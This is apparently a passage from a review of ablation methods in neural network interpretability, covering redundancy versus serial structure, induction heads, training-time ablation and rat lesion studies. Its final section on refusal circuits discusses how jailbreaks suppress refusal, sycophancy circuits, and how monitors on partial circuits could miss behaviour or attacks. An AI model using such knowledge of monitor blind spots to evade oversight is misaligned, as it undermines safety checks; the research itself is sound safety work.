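For three redundant components, this is 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = +1. For three components in series, it is 1 − 0 + 0 − 0, which is also +1, so the three-way interaction can't distinguish the two structures on its own. A simpler remedy is to ablate C first and then test the interaction between A and B, which is −1 if the components are redundant and 0 if they are in series, because removing C has already broken the chain.

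*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) tested all seven possible ablations for each of eight triplets of features in a model of gene activity. It reports that redundancy deepened from pairs to triplets, but it uses "redundancy" in a different sense. Removing two features together had less effect than the sum of the separate removals, which makes the interaction positive. Two features that influence the same later features would produce this pattern, but so would two stages of a chain. If each feature could compensate for the loss of the other, removing both would have more effect than that sum.

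### Too many combinations

A set of n components has 2ⁿ subsets. Eight components have only 256, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triplets and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Researchers therefore have to narrow the list of candidates or sample the combinations.

One sampling method uses Shapley values, which come from a problem in game theory about how to divide a payoff among players. A researcher starts with every component ablated, restores them one at a time in some order, and records how much performance rises at each step. The Shapley value of component i is its average contribution over all n! orders:

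φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [Y(Sᵢ and i) − Y(Sᵢ)]

Here Sᵢ is the set of components restored before i. A random sample of orders gives an unbiased estimate. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, describe the sampled version as suitable for up to 100 elements.

One study applied Shapley values to 148 stroke patients, dividing each side of the brain into eight regions. The patients can't cover all 256 possible combinations of damage, so a machine-learning model predicted the missing scores. The recommended version of the model has a linear kernel, which adds the regions' contributions before it produces a score. Its predictions are therefore poor evidence of how the regions interact.

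Shapley values also fail to distinguish these structures. Two components get ½ each whether they are in series, redundant, or additive with equal effects. If components are restored one at a time, performance rises only when the last one returns in a chain, and only when the first one returns in a redundant pair. In an additive pair, each component adds the same amount whenever it returns. Researchers can see these differences in the individual steps, but not in the Shapley values, which average over them.

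Another option is to fit a statistical model to a sample of combinations. *Structure is not mechanism* did this with ten rows of weights in DNABERT-2. Adding terms for all 45 pairs substantially improved predictions for held-out combinations. The largest term was for the pair that had raised the loss by 2.04.

### Three stages of rule induction

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used ablation to support a serial account. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern made from random words, such as "lamp river lamp", and asked it to complete a third. The model was right 95% of the time. In their account, heads in early layers mark each word's role in the pattern (A or B), heads in middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in later layers retrieve the word that has that role.

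To find these heads, Yang and colleagues swapped outputs between prompts in which the same word had different roles, or different words had the same role. They then ablated the heads of each type in order of their scores, using 20 new prompts. For all three types, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. As a control, they ablated the lowest-scoring head in the same layer instead of each chosen head. They had to ablate almost every head in the model this way before the probability fell as far.

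We would expect three steep curves if all three stages were necessary, and the control makes it unlikely that a general loss of capacity in those layers explains them. The control is lenient, though, because the lowest-scoring heads may do very little. Using random heads would have been a harder test.

The evidence that the groups work in sequence comes from the swaps, whose effects appeared in early, middle and late layers as the account predicts. The curves do not show this order. Ablating two groups together wouldn't show it either, because ablating any one group already reduces performance to the floor, so the interaction would be positive for almost any structure. A more direct test would be to ablate the early heads and check whether the middle heads still predict the right role.

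### Copying in six models

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped attention heads by how closely their weights align, without running the model on any text. In each of six models, Wang took the group with the most induction heads and tested copying. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and the copying gain was the drop in loss from the first block to the second. These are the percentages of the gain that mean ablation destroyed:

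| Model | Five strongest induction heads | Those of the five in the group | Rest of the group | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6 | 1.0 | 102.0 | 108.5 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0 | 18.5 | 92.1 | 86.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3 | 35.7 | 96.9 | 97.1 |

Removing the five induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain. The highest figure comes from GPT-Neo, where removing random sets of heads destroyed at least 63.5%, and Wang does not count that model as evidence. Wang interprets the low figures in GPT-2 medium and large as extreme compensation. Model size may also matter. Five heads are a much smaller share of GPT-2 large's 720 heads than of GPT-2 small's 144, and other induction heads could have been copying all along.

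In GPT-2 small, ablating the five heads removed 60.8% of the copying gain and ablating the rest of the group removed 72.9%, which adds up to 133.7%. Ablating the whole group removed 94.7%, so the interaction is +39 points. But ablation can remove only about 100% of the gain, and that limit alone accounts for nearly 34 of those points, so the positive interaction is poor evidence of a chain.

Splitting the same heads differently gives an interaction of the opposite sign. The remaining 25 heads in the group include a previous-token head, which tells each position what came just before it. Induction heads normally use this information. Removing the previous-token head destroyed 1.9% of the gain and removing the other 24 heads destroyed 13.5%, but removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%. The interaction is −57.5 points and does not involve a floor effect. Removing matched random sets of 25 heads destroyed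 at most 3.5%.

Both results could arise if induction heads depend on earlier heads, several of which can supply the same information. The induction heads would then be in series with the earlier heads, but the earlier heads that supply the same information would be redundant with each other. An interaction describes only the sets that a researcher chose to compare, so dividing the same circuit differently can reveal a different relation.

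### A large circuit with a small core

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* tested both sufficiency and necessity. It used pairs of prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing. To measure sufficiency, the researchers ran the "flooded" sentence but set selected connections to their values from the "inspected" sentence. They looked for the smallest circuit that moved the model's preference at least 85% of the way to its preference on the "inspected" sentence. Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74% of its connections, and the other three models needed between 7% and 13%.

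To measure how necessary the highest-ranked connections were, they broke them while running the "inspected" sentence. Breaking the top 20 removed at least 94% of the difference in preference in every model. They also broke other sets of 20 from the next 180 in the ranking, and the most damaging of these still left at least 58% of the difference.

A circuit can be large and still depend on a few connections. Restoring the behaviour requires a complete route from the input to the output, but cutting that route at its narrowest point is enough to stop the behaviour. The narrowest point here seems to be near the input, since the connection from the input to the first MLP ranked among the most important, although that MLP contributed little directly to the final preference.

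Breaking these connections deleted information and also inserted values from the other sentence, and the model then responded almost as if the verb had been "flooded". This shows that the 20 connections carry the difference between the verbs, but other parts of the model may compute what that difference implies about animacy. The larger circuits were also partly specific to the original test. With new sentences and named people or things as the answers, their accuracy was 5% to 52%, compared with 84% to 94% for the full models.

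### Necessary but not specific

A component can be necessary for a task because the model needs it for every task. Li and Subramani tested this with five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each task, they ranked the attention heads and MLPs on each of 1,000 examples and defined the circuit as those in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating a matched random set, so the circuits passed the usual test of necessity.

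They then ablated each task's circuit and measured performance on the other tasks. With their main ranking method, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. A floor effect could explain part of the accuracy result, since removing several whole MLPs may leave little accuracy to lose on any task. But the overlap between the circuits doesn't depend on accuracy, and it also suggests that the circuits are not very task-specific.

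Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but they varied from one example to the next. The task's circuit covered a median of 3.9% of the neurons selected for a single example, compared with 88.6% for circuits of heads and MLPs. On the Mary-and-John task, ablating the neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

The ranking method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits that shared 23% of their combined heads and MLPs. When Li and Subramani used their main method on two different tasks, the circuits overlapped by 56% on average.

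## Ablation during training: slower learning or a plateau

Li and Subramani, like most researchers who study circuits, ablated components of finished models. As Barez and colleagues point out, this can show that a model depends on a circuit at that stage of its training, but not that it gained an ability because the circuit formed. To test whether it did, researchers have to remove a part before or during training and compare learning curves. If the damaged network learns more slowly, other parts may have replaced the missing one, but if it plateaus permanently, the part may have been essential. A network with only two weights can show when these inferences fail.

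### Two weights in series

Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, a and b, and the correct output is 1. The loss is

L = ½(1 − ab)²

Training changes each weight at a rate given by the slope of the loss:

da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab)

If an experimenter fixes a at 0, the rate of change of b is also 0. No change in b can affect the output while a is 0, so the loss stays on a plateau at ½ however long training lasts.

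Now suppose the network has K of these paths in parallel and adds up their outputs, so that L = ½(1 − Σaᵢbᵢ)². If every weight starts at a small value ε, the total output S starts at Kε² and follows

dS/dt = 2S(1 − S)

The output rises slowly while the weights are small, then quickly, and then levels off at 1. It gets halfway after a time of about

t = ½ ln(1/(Kε²))

For ε = 0.01, this is 3.6 units of time with eight paths and 4.6 with one. Removing seven of the eight paths before training therefore delays learning by one unit, and the loss still falls to zero.

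Removing the same seven paths after training does much more harm. Each path then supplies an eighth of the output, so the remaining path leaves only 0.125. The trained network has an additive structure, but any one path can learn the whole task if the others are missing during training, because its weights keep growing.

### Plateaus that end

A serial stage can also be weak rather than missing. Suppose the network has one path, b starts near zero, and the experimenter fixes a at a small value c. The output is then

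cb = 1 − e^(−c²t)

Learning slows by a factor of 1/c², because b has to grow to 1/c instead of 1 and its gradient starts at c instead of 1. With c = 0.1, learning takes a hundred times as long as with c = 1. After 5 units of time, this network has reached 5% of the correct output, while the intact network with eight paths has reached 95%. A researcher who stopped the run there would mistake slow learning for a plateau.

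The weakened network has no spare path, yet it eventually solves the task, so slower learning does not prove redundancy. A plateau in a finite run does not prove that a part is necessary either. For example, a network that has lost seven of its eight paths reaches only 4% of the correct output after 3 units of training time, but it gets most of the way there in the next 3.

The two kinds of damage produce different curves. Removing parallel paths moves the curve to the right, but the output still takes 2.2 units to rise from 10% to 90%. Weakening a stage to 0.1 stretches that rise to 220 units. A researcher can also measure the gradient at the surviving weights, which is zero if a stage is missing and small but steady if a stage is weak. In a real network, with noisy gradients and many routes to the output, both differences would be harder to see.

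### Eight heads for one task

Induction heads are the best-studied real case. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. A previous-token head in an early layer records in the vector at "Lovelace" that the previous token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and raises the logit for "Lovelace". The two heads work in series, because the induction head can't attend to the right position without the record.

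For *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model could not memorize them. Accuracy settled at 50% when the model had learned only to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, then rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

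All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree, and Head 3 was the strongest. In the trained model, ablating Head 3 lowered accuracy by about 1%, and ablating any other second-layer head made almost no difference. But accuracy was about 98% when Head 3 was the only head left in its layer, and some of the other heads also worked well alone.

Singh and colleagues describe the heads as both additive and redundant. These descriptions are compatible if the heads' contributions to the correct label's margin add up, and either Head 3 alone or the other seven heads together can make that margin positive on nearly every question.

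They then trained the network eight times from the same starting weights, each time with only one of the eight second-layer heads active. Every network reached near-perfect accuracy on the training data, but the sudden improvement came later than in the full network. The heads are therefore alternatives to one another, and having more of them mainly speeds up learning.

The toy model predicts the delay but doesn't fully explain the order in which the heads learned. In the model, parallel paths that start with slightly different weights grow in proportion, so the path that learns fastest alone also ends up strongest in the full network. Head 3 fits this prediction, but Head 1 was the third slowest when trained alone, even though it was the second to emerge and the second strongest in the full network. Singh and colleagues suggest that Head 3 may have helped Head 1 learn, in which case the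 heads are more than independent backups.

These runs left the first layer intact, so they show redundancy only among the second-layer heads. The first layer had three previous-token heads, which fed into the induction heads in a many-to-many pattern. When Singh and colleagues ablated all three in the trained model, without changing the content that the second layer could copy, accuracy fell to 70%.

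### Clamping parts of the circuit

Clamping supplies a finished part from the start of training instead of removing one. In the two-weight model, clamping a at 1 makes the loss ½(1 − b)², which falls smoothly from the start, and the output gets halfway to its target in 0.7 units of training time. This takes 4.6 units when both weights learn from 0.01, and about 99 when three weights in series do, with almost all of that time spent on a plateau.

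A long plateau followed by a sudden drop can come from an undamaged chain whose stages all start weak, because each stage has little gradient until the others have grown. Clamping enough of the stages should remove the plateau.

Singh and colleagues tested this in the network that had only Head 3 in its second layer. They clamped different steps of the induction circuit and compared the loss curves:

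| Steps clamped | Loss during training |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and matching | Smooth decline |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and copying | Nearly smooth decline |

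They concluded that three interacting subcircuits cause the sudden improvement. One records the previous token, one matches the current character to that record, and one copies the label to the output. The experiments showed that copying contributed to the delay, although researchers had often assumed it was easy to learn.

Matching took longer to learn when the training data had more kinds of character, and copying took much longer when it had more labels. Neither change slowed the other step, so this is a double dissociation between two steps that work in series.

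When Singh and colleagues inserted a perfect matching step into each checkpoint of an ordinary training run, the ability to copy seemed to appear suddenly. When they clamped the matching step to be perfect throughout training, copying improved smoothly. In the ordinary run, copying had little gradient until the other steps began to work, so its sudden appearance did not mean that it was hard to learn.

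A clamp, like an ablation, can have side effects. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token made little difference, but forcing all eight to do so slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of those heads had been helping the network learn to copy.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) isolated a similar chain. It reduced the behaviour of a small transformer to 19 parameters, three of which grew large and together formed an induction head. Training only those three still produced a sudden drop in loss, slightly earlier than before, so the drop did not depend on the other 16.

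### The plateau in one-layer models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, provides evidence of a lasting plateau. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as a model's loss on the 50th token minus its loss on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. At 0.4, a model gives the correct 500th token, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never had the sudden gain.

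The plateau alone is weak evidence, because one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many ways. There is also a structural reason to expect it, since a previous-token head can't pass its record to an induction head in the same layer. To test this explanation, Olsson and colleagues gave one-layer models another way to get the record. In attention, each position has a key, a vector that helps determine how much later positions attend to it. They let each head mix a position's key with the key of the position before:

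new keyⱼ = w × keyⱼ + (1 − w) × keyⱼ₋₁

The model learns a number w between 0 and 1 for each head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning after all, and deeper models developed it earlier.

The change added only one trainable number per head, so a general lack of capacity is a poor explanation of the original plateau. Olsson and colleagues also raise the possibility that the sudden gain comes when a model learns to combine its layers, and that induction heads are just one consequence. The result weakens this explanation too, because a one-layer model has only one attention layer and can't combine it with another.

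However, the altered keys could also help other mechanisms that use the previous token. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for greatly improved in-context learning, and warn that larger models may also use other mechanisms.

### Training without copying

Their broader hypothesis was that induction heads account for most in-context learning, including abstract kinds. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether abstract in-context learning depends on the sudden appearance of copying. In the abstract tasks, a model sees five examples of a relation, such as countries paired with their capitals, and has to apply the relation to a new item.

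Two models with a billion parameters each were trained on the same text. For one, the loss left out every token that a model could predict by finding an earlier matching pair of tokens and copying what followed. These made up 31.7% of the tokens. The model still read them, but training did not reward it for predicting them.

On repeated random sequences, the final accuracy of the model trained with copying suppressed was 66% lower, in relative terms, than the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads at some point gave more than 80% of their attention to the positions an induction head should look at, but only one head did so in the model with copying suppressed. The loss of copying came from which tokens Şahin and colleagues left out rather than how many, because a control run that left out the same number at random copied about as well as the ordinary model. After 5,000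 steps, the control copied random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model with copying suppressed.

Abstract in-context learning survived. These are the average scores on 34 tasks:

| Model | Ordinary training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 1 billion, answer absent from examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
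| 2.8 billion parameters | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| 2.8 billion, answer absent from examples | 18.4% | 30.3% |

Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can score by copying it. Şahin and colleagues therefore also tested the models with examples whose answers all differed from the right one. The suppressed models did better on this version, but they may not have learned the relations better. Copying from these examples always gives a wrong answer, so a strong tendency to copy lowers a model's score.

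Copying was weakened but not eliminated, so abstract learning might still have depended on what remained. The toy model suggests that if copying were a serial stage on the way to abstract learning, weakening it should have delayed that learning. But on a test where the right answer was absent from the examples, the two models acquired the abstract abilities at about the same time. In two additional pairs of runs, all the models scored below 3% on this test until step 3,000 and then improved together. A harsher version of the training reduced copying by 89%, and on the same test that model still beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly.

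This is good evidence that these abstract abilities do not need the usual sudden formation of induction heads. The tasks were fairly simple, and even the ordinary models scored poorly on them, so harder kinds of abstraction could behave differently.

The result is consistent with the plateau that Olsson and colleagues found, because their measure mostly reflects copying. When Şahin and colleagues applied the same measure only to tokens that could not be copied, the ordinary model showed no sudden gain either. The one-layer plateau shows that models need previous-token information for a large gain on that measure, not that they need it for every kind of learning from examples.

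### Other routes to the same result

Şahin and colleagues first tried to suppress induction heads directly by adding a penalty to the loss whenever heads attended to the positions an induction head would attend to. The heads stopped attending there, but the model learned to copy by reading the information from a neighbouring position. They also tried resetting the weights of every head that began to behave like an induction head. A model with 160 million parameters then formed about three times as many induction heads as usual, much as models can relearn knowledge that developers have tried to remove.

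If a damaged network recovers by learning another solution, the task does not require the missing part, but the intact network did not necessarily contain a replacement. In the experiments with single induction heads, each replacement already existed in the full network, but the model that copied from a neighbouring position developed a new method in response to the penalty.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports a clear case in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads normally specialize in linking grammatically related words. When the researchers suppressed this pattern during training, the model learned another strategy, which relied more on the meaning of distant words and less on nearby grammar. Its loss still fell, but more gradually. Şahin and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that the grammatical pattern is necessary for later grammatical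 abilities. Someone looking only at the overall loss could therefore conclude that the model had replaced the missing part, when a test of grammar would show that it had not.

### Luck and timing

Even undamaged networks acquire the same ability at very different times. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size. All the models of the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated string. Some smaller models had not learned to do so by the end of training, although others of the same size and architecture had.

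If one damaged network fails to learn, that is therefore only weak evidence that the missing part was necessary. Suppose 30% of intact networks also fail, and that removing a necessary part makes failure certain. A single failure multiplies the odds that the part was necessary by 1/0.3, or about 3. If three damaged networks with different starting points all fail, the odds rise by a factor of about 37.

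Baherwani and colleagues also examined what was missing just before an ability appeared. They took the last saved model without the ability and replaced its heads' attention patterns with those of the next saved model, which had it. Replacing the patterns in 16 heads recovered most of the difference between the two models. The rest of the network could apparently use these patterns before training had produced them.

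Variation between starting points can also hide a real delay. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) trained small transformers on strings that each had several possible answers and a two-character selector indicating the right one. The networks first ignored the selector and gave each possible answer equal probability. They stayed on this plateau, typically for thousands of steps, before suddenly learning to use the selector. Across sets of three runs that differed only in random seed, the standard deviation of the waiting time ranged from 22% to 71% of the mean, with a median of 31%. At the median, the difference between two groups of three runs has a standard error of about 25% of the mean, so an ablation that delayed learning by a quarter could easily go unnoticed.

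Some of these plateaus lasted longer than the experiment was meant to. Sahasrabudhe counted a learning rate as a failure if any of its three runs had not learned within 50,000 steps. At one learning rate that failed this test, the plateau eventually ended, with a reported waiting time of 68,350 steps, about six times the average at a lower learning rate.

A network with only linear layers stayed on the plateau for all 30,000 steps of its run. This doesn't show that the plateau was permanent, since some transformers took longer than that to leave it. The stronger evidence is that using the selector requires combining it with the string nonlinearly, which a linear network can't do. Similarly, the one-layer model's architecture explains why more training would not move it off its plateau.

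The effect of an ablation also depends on when in training the researcher performs it. Sahasrabudhe set the output of one first-layer head to zero at three stages. With 20 possible answers per string, this raised the loss by 0.02 before the sudden improvement, 1.72 during it and 3.69 afterwards. Testing the head only at the first stage would have made it look irrelevant.

The missing selector probably doesn't account for all of the last figure. A network that used the string but not the selector would have a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0, and the ablated network's loss was higher. Either the head also carried information about the string, or the zeros caused errors in later layers.

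Different heads can matter at different times in training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested how well small language models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. In a model with 14 million parameters, ablating one head hurt performance early in training, and ablating another head in the same layer hurt it later. Ablating both hurt it more consistently throughout. The heads' importance shifted over time, so someone who tested them at only one stage might think they were redundant.

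The same happens with induction heads in larger models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about a billion parameters through training. A screening method could identify two-thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit after 0.3 to 2% of training, but some heads that were strong early in training later weakened. Some of these became attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the start of the text, and ablation showed that they no longer contributed to induction.

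### Rats that needed motor cortex only to learn

A part can be essential for learning a task and unnecessary for performing it. Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) found this for the motor cortex of rats in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*. According to BrainFacts' *Brain Mechanisms of Skill Learning*, a rat had to press a lever twice, about 0.7 seconds apart, and typically took around 10,000 trials to learn the timing. Each rat developed its own sequence of movements to fill the gap.

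When Kawai and colleagues removed motor cortex from rats that had already learned the task, the lesions had no discernible effect on the skill. The rats performed their individual sequences on the first day of testing, which left little time for relearning. Rats that lost motor cortex before training never learned such sequences. Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015) reports that Bence Olveczky, who led the research, had expected learned movements to originate in motor cortex.

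The toy networks above can't behave like this, because their output always depends on the parts that had to be present during training. A simple model of teaching can. Let w be the strength of a skill stored elsewhere in the brain, and T the strength of a teaching signal from motor cortex:

dw/dt = T(1 − w)

If T is 0 from the start, w never grows, but setting T to 0 after w has reached 1 changes nothing. Kawai and colleagues likewise propose that motor cortex tutors deeper brain circuits. *Learning multiple variable-speed sequences in striatum via cortical tutoring* develops this into a detailed model in which cortex teaches the striatum a sequence of activity that the striatum can then produce alone.

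The failure to learn was a plateau in a finite experiment, so a weak teaching signal from another region could in principle have succeeded with more training. Slides by Olveczky (2015) compare 11 rats with lesions to 15 intact ones over 30,000 trials, about three times as many as rats usually need, and include a rat that trained for two months after losing motor cortex. A later study, *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, found a similar deficit after damage to one part of the striatum. None of those rats reached the required standard within 30,000 trials, and the ones that continued beyond 60,000 still did not reach it. Learning also required the motor cortex neurons that project to this part of the striatum. That finding supports the idea of tutoring better than longer training alone could.

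Ablating a part before training and ablating it afterwards can therefore give any combination of results:

| | Training without the part succeeds | Training without the part fails |
|---|---|---|
| Removing it afterwards does little harm | Any second-layer head except Head 3 | Motor cortex, for the lever task |
| Removing it afterwards does serious harm | The context blocks in the DNA networks | Previous-token information, for induction |

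The result for motor cortex also depends on the task. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) trained rats to make sequences of three movements. Some sequences were practised until they became automatic, while others changed according to external cues. How much the rats relied on motor cortex depended on how flexible they had to be, so the finding that motor cortex is dispensable in the lever task does not extend to learned movement in general.

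## Safety claims that rest on ablation

Kawai and colleagues needed lesions both before and after training to find out what motor cortex does for the lever task. Claims about the safety of a language model also go wrong when a researcher runs an ablation that bears on one question and draws a conclusion about another. Three claims are easy to confuse:

| Claim | Result that would support it | Rival explanation that remains |
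|---|---|---|
| Necessity: the model needs these components for a safety behaviour | Ablating them weakens the behaviour far more than ablating matched components | The ablation fed later components inputs that no text would produce |
| Completeness: these components are the whole mechanism, so watching them is enough | They produce the behaviour with everything else ablated, and nothing else produces it without them | Other inputs use a different route |
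| Removal: a capability or piece of knowledge is gone | The model resembles one that never had it, and relearns it no faster | The model stores it in a form the tests cannot detect |

Research on refusal offers good tests of necessity and completeness. The question of removal arises mainly in unlearning, where developers train a model to lose particular knowledge and keep the rest.

### From detecting harm to refusing

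*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) proposes that language models trained to refuse harmful requests do so using three kinds of component. Detection heads, mostly in early and middle layers, attend to the words that make a request harmful. Safety neurons in the MLPs strengthen the resulting signal, and refusal heads turn it into a refusal as the model writes its answer.

They tested this in six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They zeroed the detection heads in steps, up to 5% of all heads, and in a separate test zeroed up to 3% of the neurons. They left the refusal heads intact and measured how strongly those heads pushed the residual stream in a direction associated with refusing. The push weakened rapidly as they zeroed more detection heads or neurons, and zeroing neurons weakened it more. Zeroing the same number of random components, averaged over ten draws, hardly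 changed it.

This is stronger evidence than an ordinary damage curve because the experiment measured the refusal heads themselves rather than refusals. If the detection heads and refusal heads worked in parallel, removing detection heads might make refusals rarer, but it wouldn't change the refusal heads. The measure is also continuous, so the drop can't be an artifact of a pass/fail threshold. The refusal heads very probably depend on the detection heads and the neurons.

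But the curves don't establish the full chain, because the neurons might supply a separate signal that the refusal heads also need. A researcher could test this by ablating the detection heads and restoring the neurons to their normal output. If the refusal heads then recovered, the detection signal would have to pass through the neurons. The random control is also lenient. Chu and colleagues drew it from the whole network apart from the refusal heads, so it could include components in layers after a refusal head, which cannot affect that head while the model is computing a token.

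A second experiment gives evidence on whether this is the only path. Chu and colleagues swapped only the detection heads' outputs between paired requests with nearly identical wording, one harmful and one neutral. Putting the neutral outputs into the harmful run breaks the signal, and putting the harmful outputs into the neutral run restores it. The table shows what percentage of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution each swap explained. The last column is the breaking percentage minus the restoring percentage, which measures the interaction between the detection heads and everything else that differs between the two runs.

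| Model | Breaking | Restoring | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.7 | 18.2 | −17.5 |
| Llama2-7B | 30.3 | 65.5 | −35.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6 | 70.6 | −36.0 |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1 | 39.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 | 51.5 | −20.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5 | 59.8 | −40.3 |

If these detection heads were the only path, both swaps would explain 100% of the effect. Breaking the signal never explained more than 35%, so most of the effect of a harmful request reached the refusal heads by other routes, perhaps through heads that scored too low to be selected. In Llama3-8B, nearly all of the effect took other routes. The interaction is negative in every model. This could be because the detection heads and the other routes can partly substitute for one another, or because a refusal head's output levels off as its input grows.

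Chu and colleagues also ablated the top-ranked components of all three kinds together and counted safe answers to harmful requests. Each request carried a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals. With 1% of components ablated, the share of safe answers fell from 75% to 2% in Llama3-8B but only from 54% to 40% in Llama2-7B, where it was still 16% with 5% ablated. These results don't support their conclusion that the components are not redundant, because removing every copy at once would also disable a redundant structure. The jailbreak had probably also brought many answers close to the boundary between refusing and complying, where a small change decides the outcome. Safe answers fell most sharply in the model whose detection heads had the least influence on its refusal heads, so a steep fall in safe answers is not a reliable sign of a strong path between those heads.

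In at least one model, refusal depends on more than one pass from input to output. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that adding a harmfulness signal at layer 10 of a multilingual model made a refusal more likely for about two layers, and that the effect had vanished by layer 18. Adding the signal again at every token the model wrote recovered about 65% of the refusal behaviour. An experiment limited to a single forward pass would not have shown this recovery.

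*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found that features critical to refusal compensated for the removal of an earlier feature by becoming active again. Single ablations would therefore understate their importance, as they did for the name movers.

### A circuit that is enough but not unique

The completeness claim needs an isolation test. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) ran one on refusal in Qwen2.5-7B in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*. They started from Arditi and colleagues' (2024) finding that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls refusal. They then looked for the connections that build up the signal along this direction by layer 15 and selected 3,000 of the 260,956 candidates.

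The intact model refused 93.8% of 64 harmful requests. With the direction removed from every layer, it refused 6.3%. When the 3,000 connections kept their normal values and all the others took their values from the run without the direction, the model refused 95.3%. When the researchers did the reverse, it refused 20.3%. Ablating the selected connections lowered the natural log-odds of refusing from 4.9 to −9.7, while ablating three random sets of the same size left the log-odds between 4.5 and 4.7.

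So these connections were both necessary and sufficient, on a continuous measure and with matched controls. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu still call the result one high-scoring graph rather than a unique circuit, and they are right to be cautious. The other connections took their values from a run on the same harmful request, so the test shows that the 3,000 connections can restore one signal in a model that has lost nothing else. It does not show that they could produce a refusal if the rest of the model had not processed the request.

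A comparison of two circuits with 10,699 connections each shows how little ablation alone says about completeness. The intact model refused 98.4% of requests in this test. Ablating one circuit cut that to 3.1% and ablating the other cut it to 6.3%, so both look equally necessary. But the model refused 90.6% of requests when it kept only one of them and 51.6% when it kept only the other. (With the refusal direction removed and neither circuit kept, it refused 31.3%.)

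The gap was wider for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ablating a circuit of 9,776 connections lowered the model's sycophancy score from 82 to 20, but that circuit alone produced a score of only 27. It took a circuit of 99,979 connections to reach 75, close to the normal score. A monitor that watched only the smaller circuit would cover connections the behaviour needs but miss most of what produces it.

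A monitor also has to work on inputs that attackers choose. *Minionese* (2026) reviews later work that revised the single-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. A monitor on the refusal heads might miss such an attack, while one on the detection heads could still flag it.

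There is some encouraging evidence for that second kind of monitor. Chu and colleagues report that the detection-head signal in Llama2-7B averaged 0.065 on harmful requests and 0.017 on safe requests written to look harmful. But a monitor has to classify each request separately, and the two averages don't show how much the signals for individual harmful and safe requests overlap.

### Heads that suppress refusal

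Ablation can also make a model refuse more. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict whether the model would refuse. In models with poor safety records, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high throughout the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

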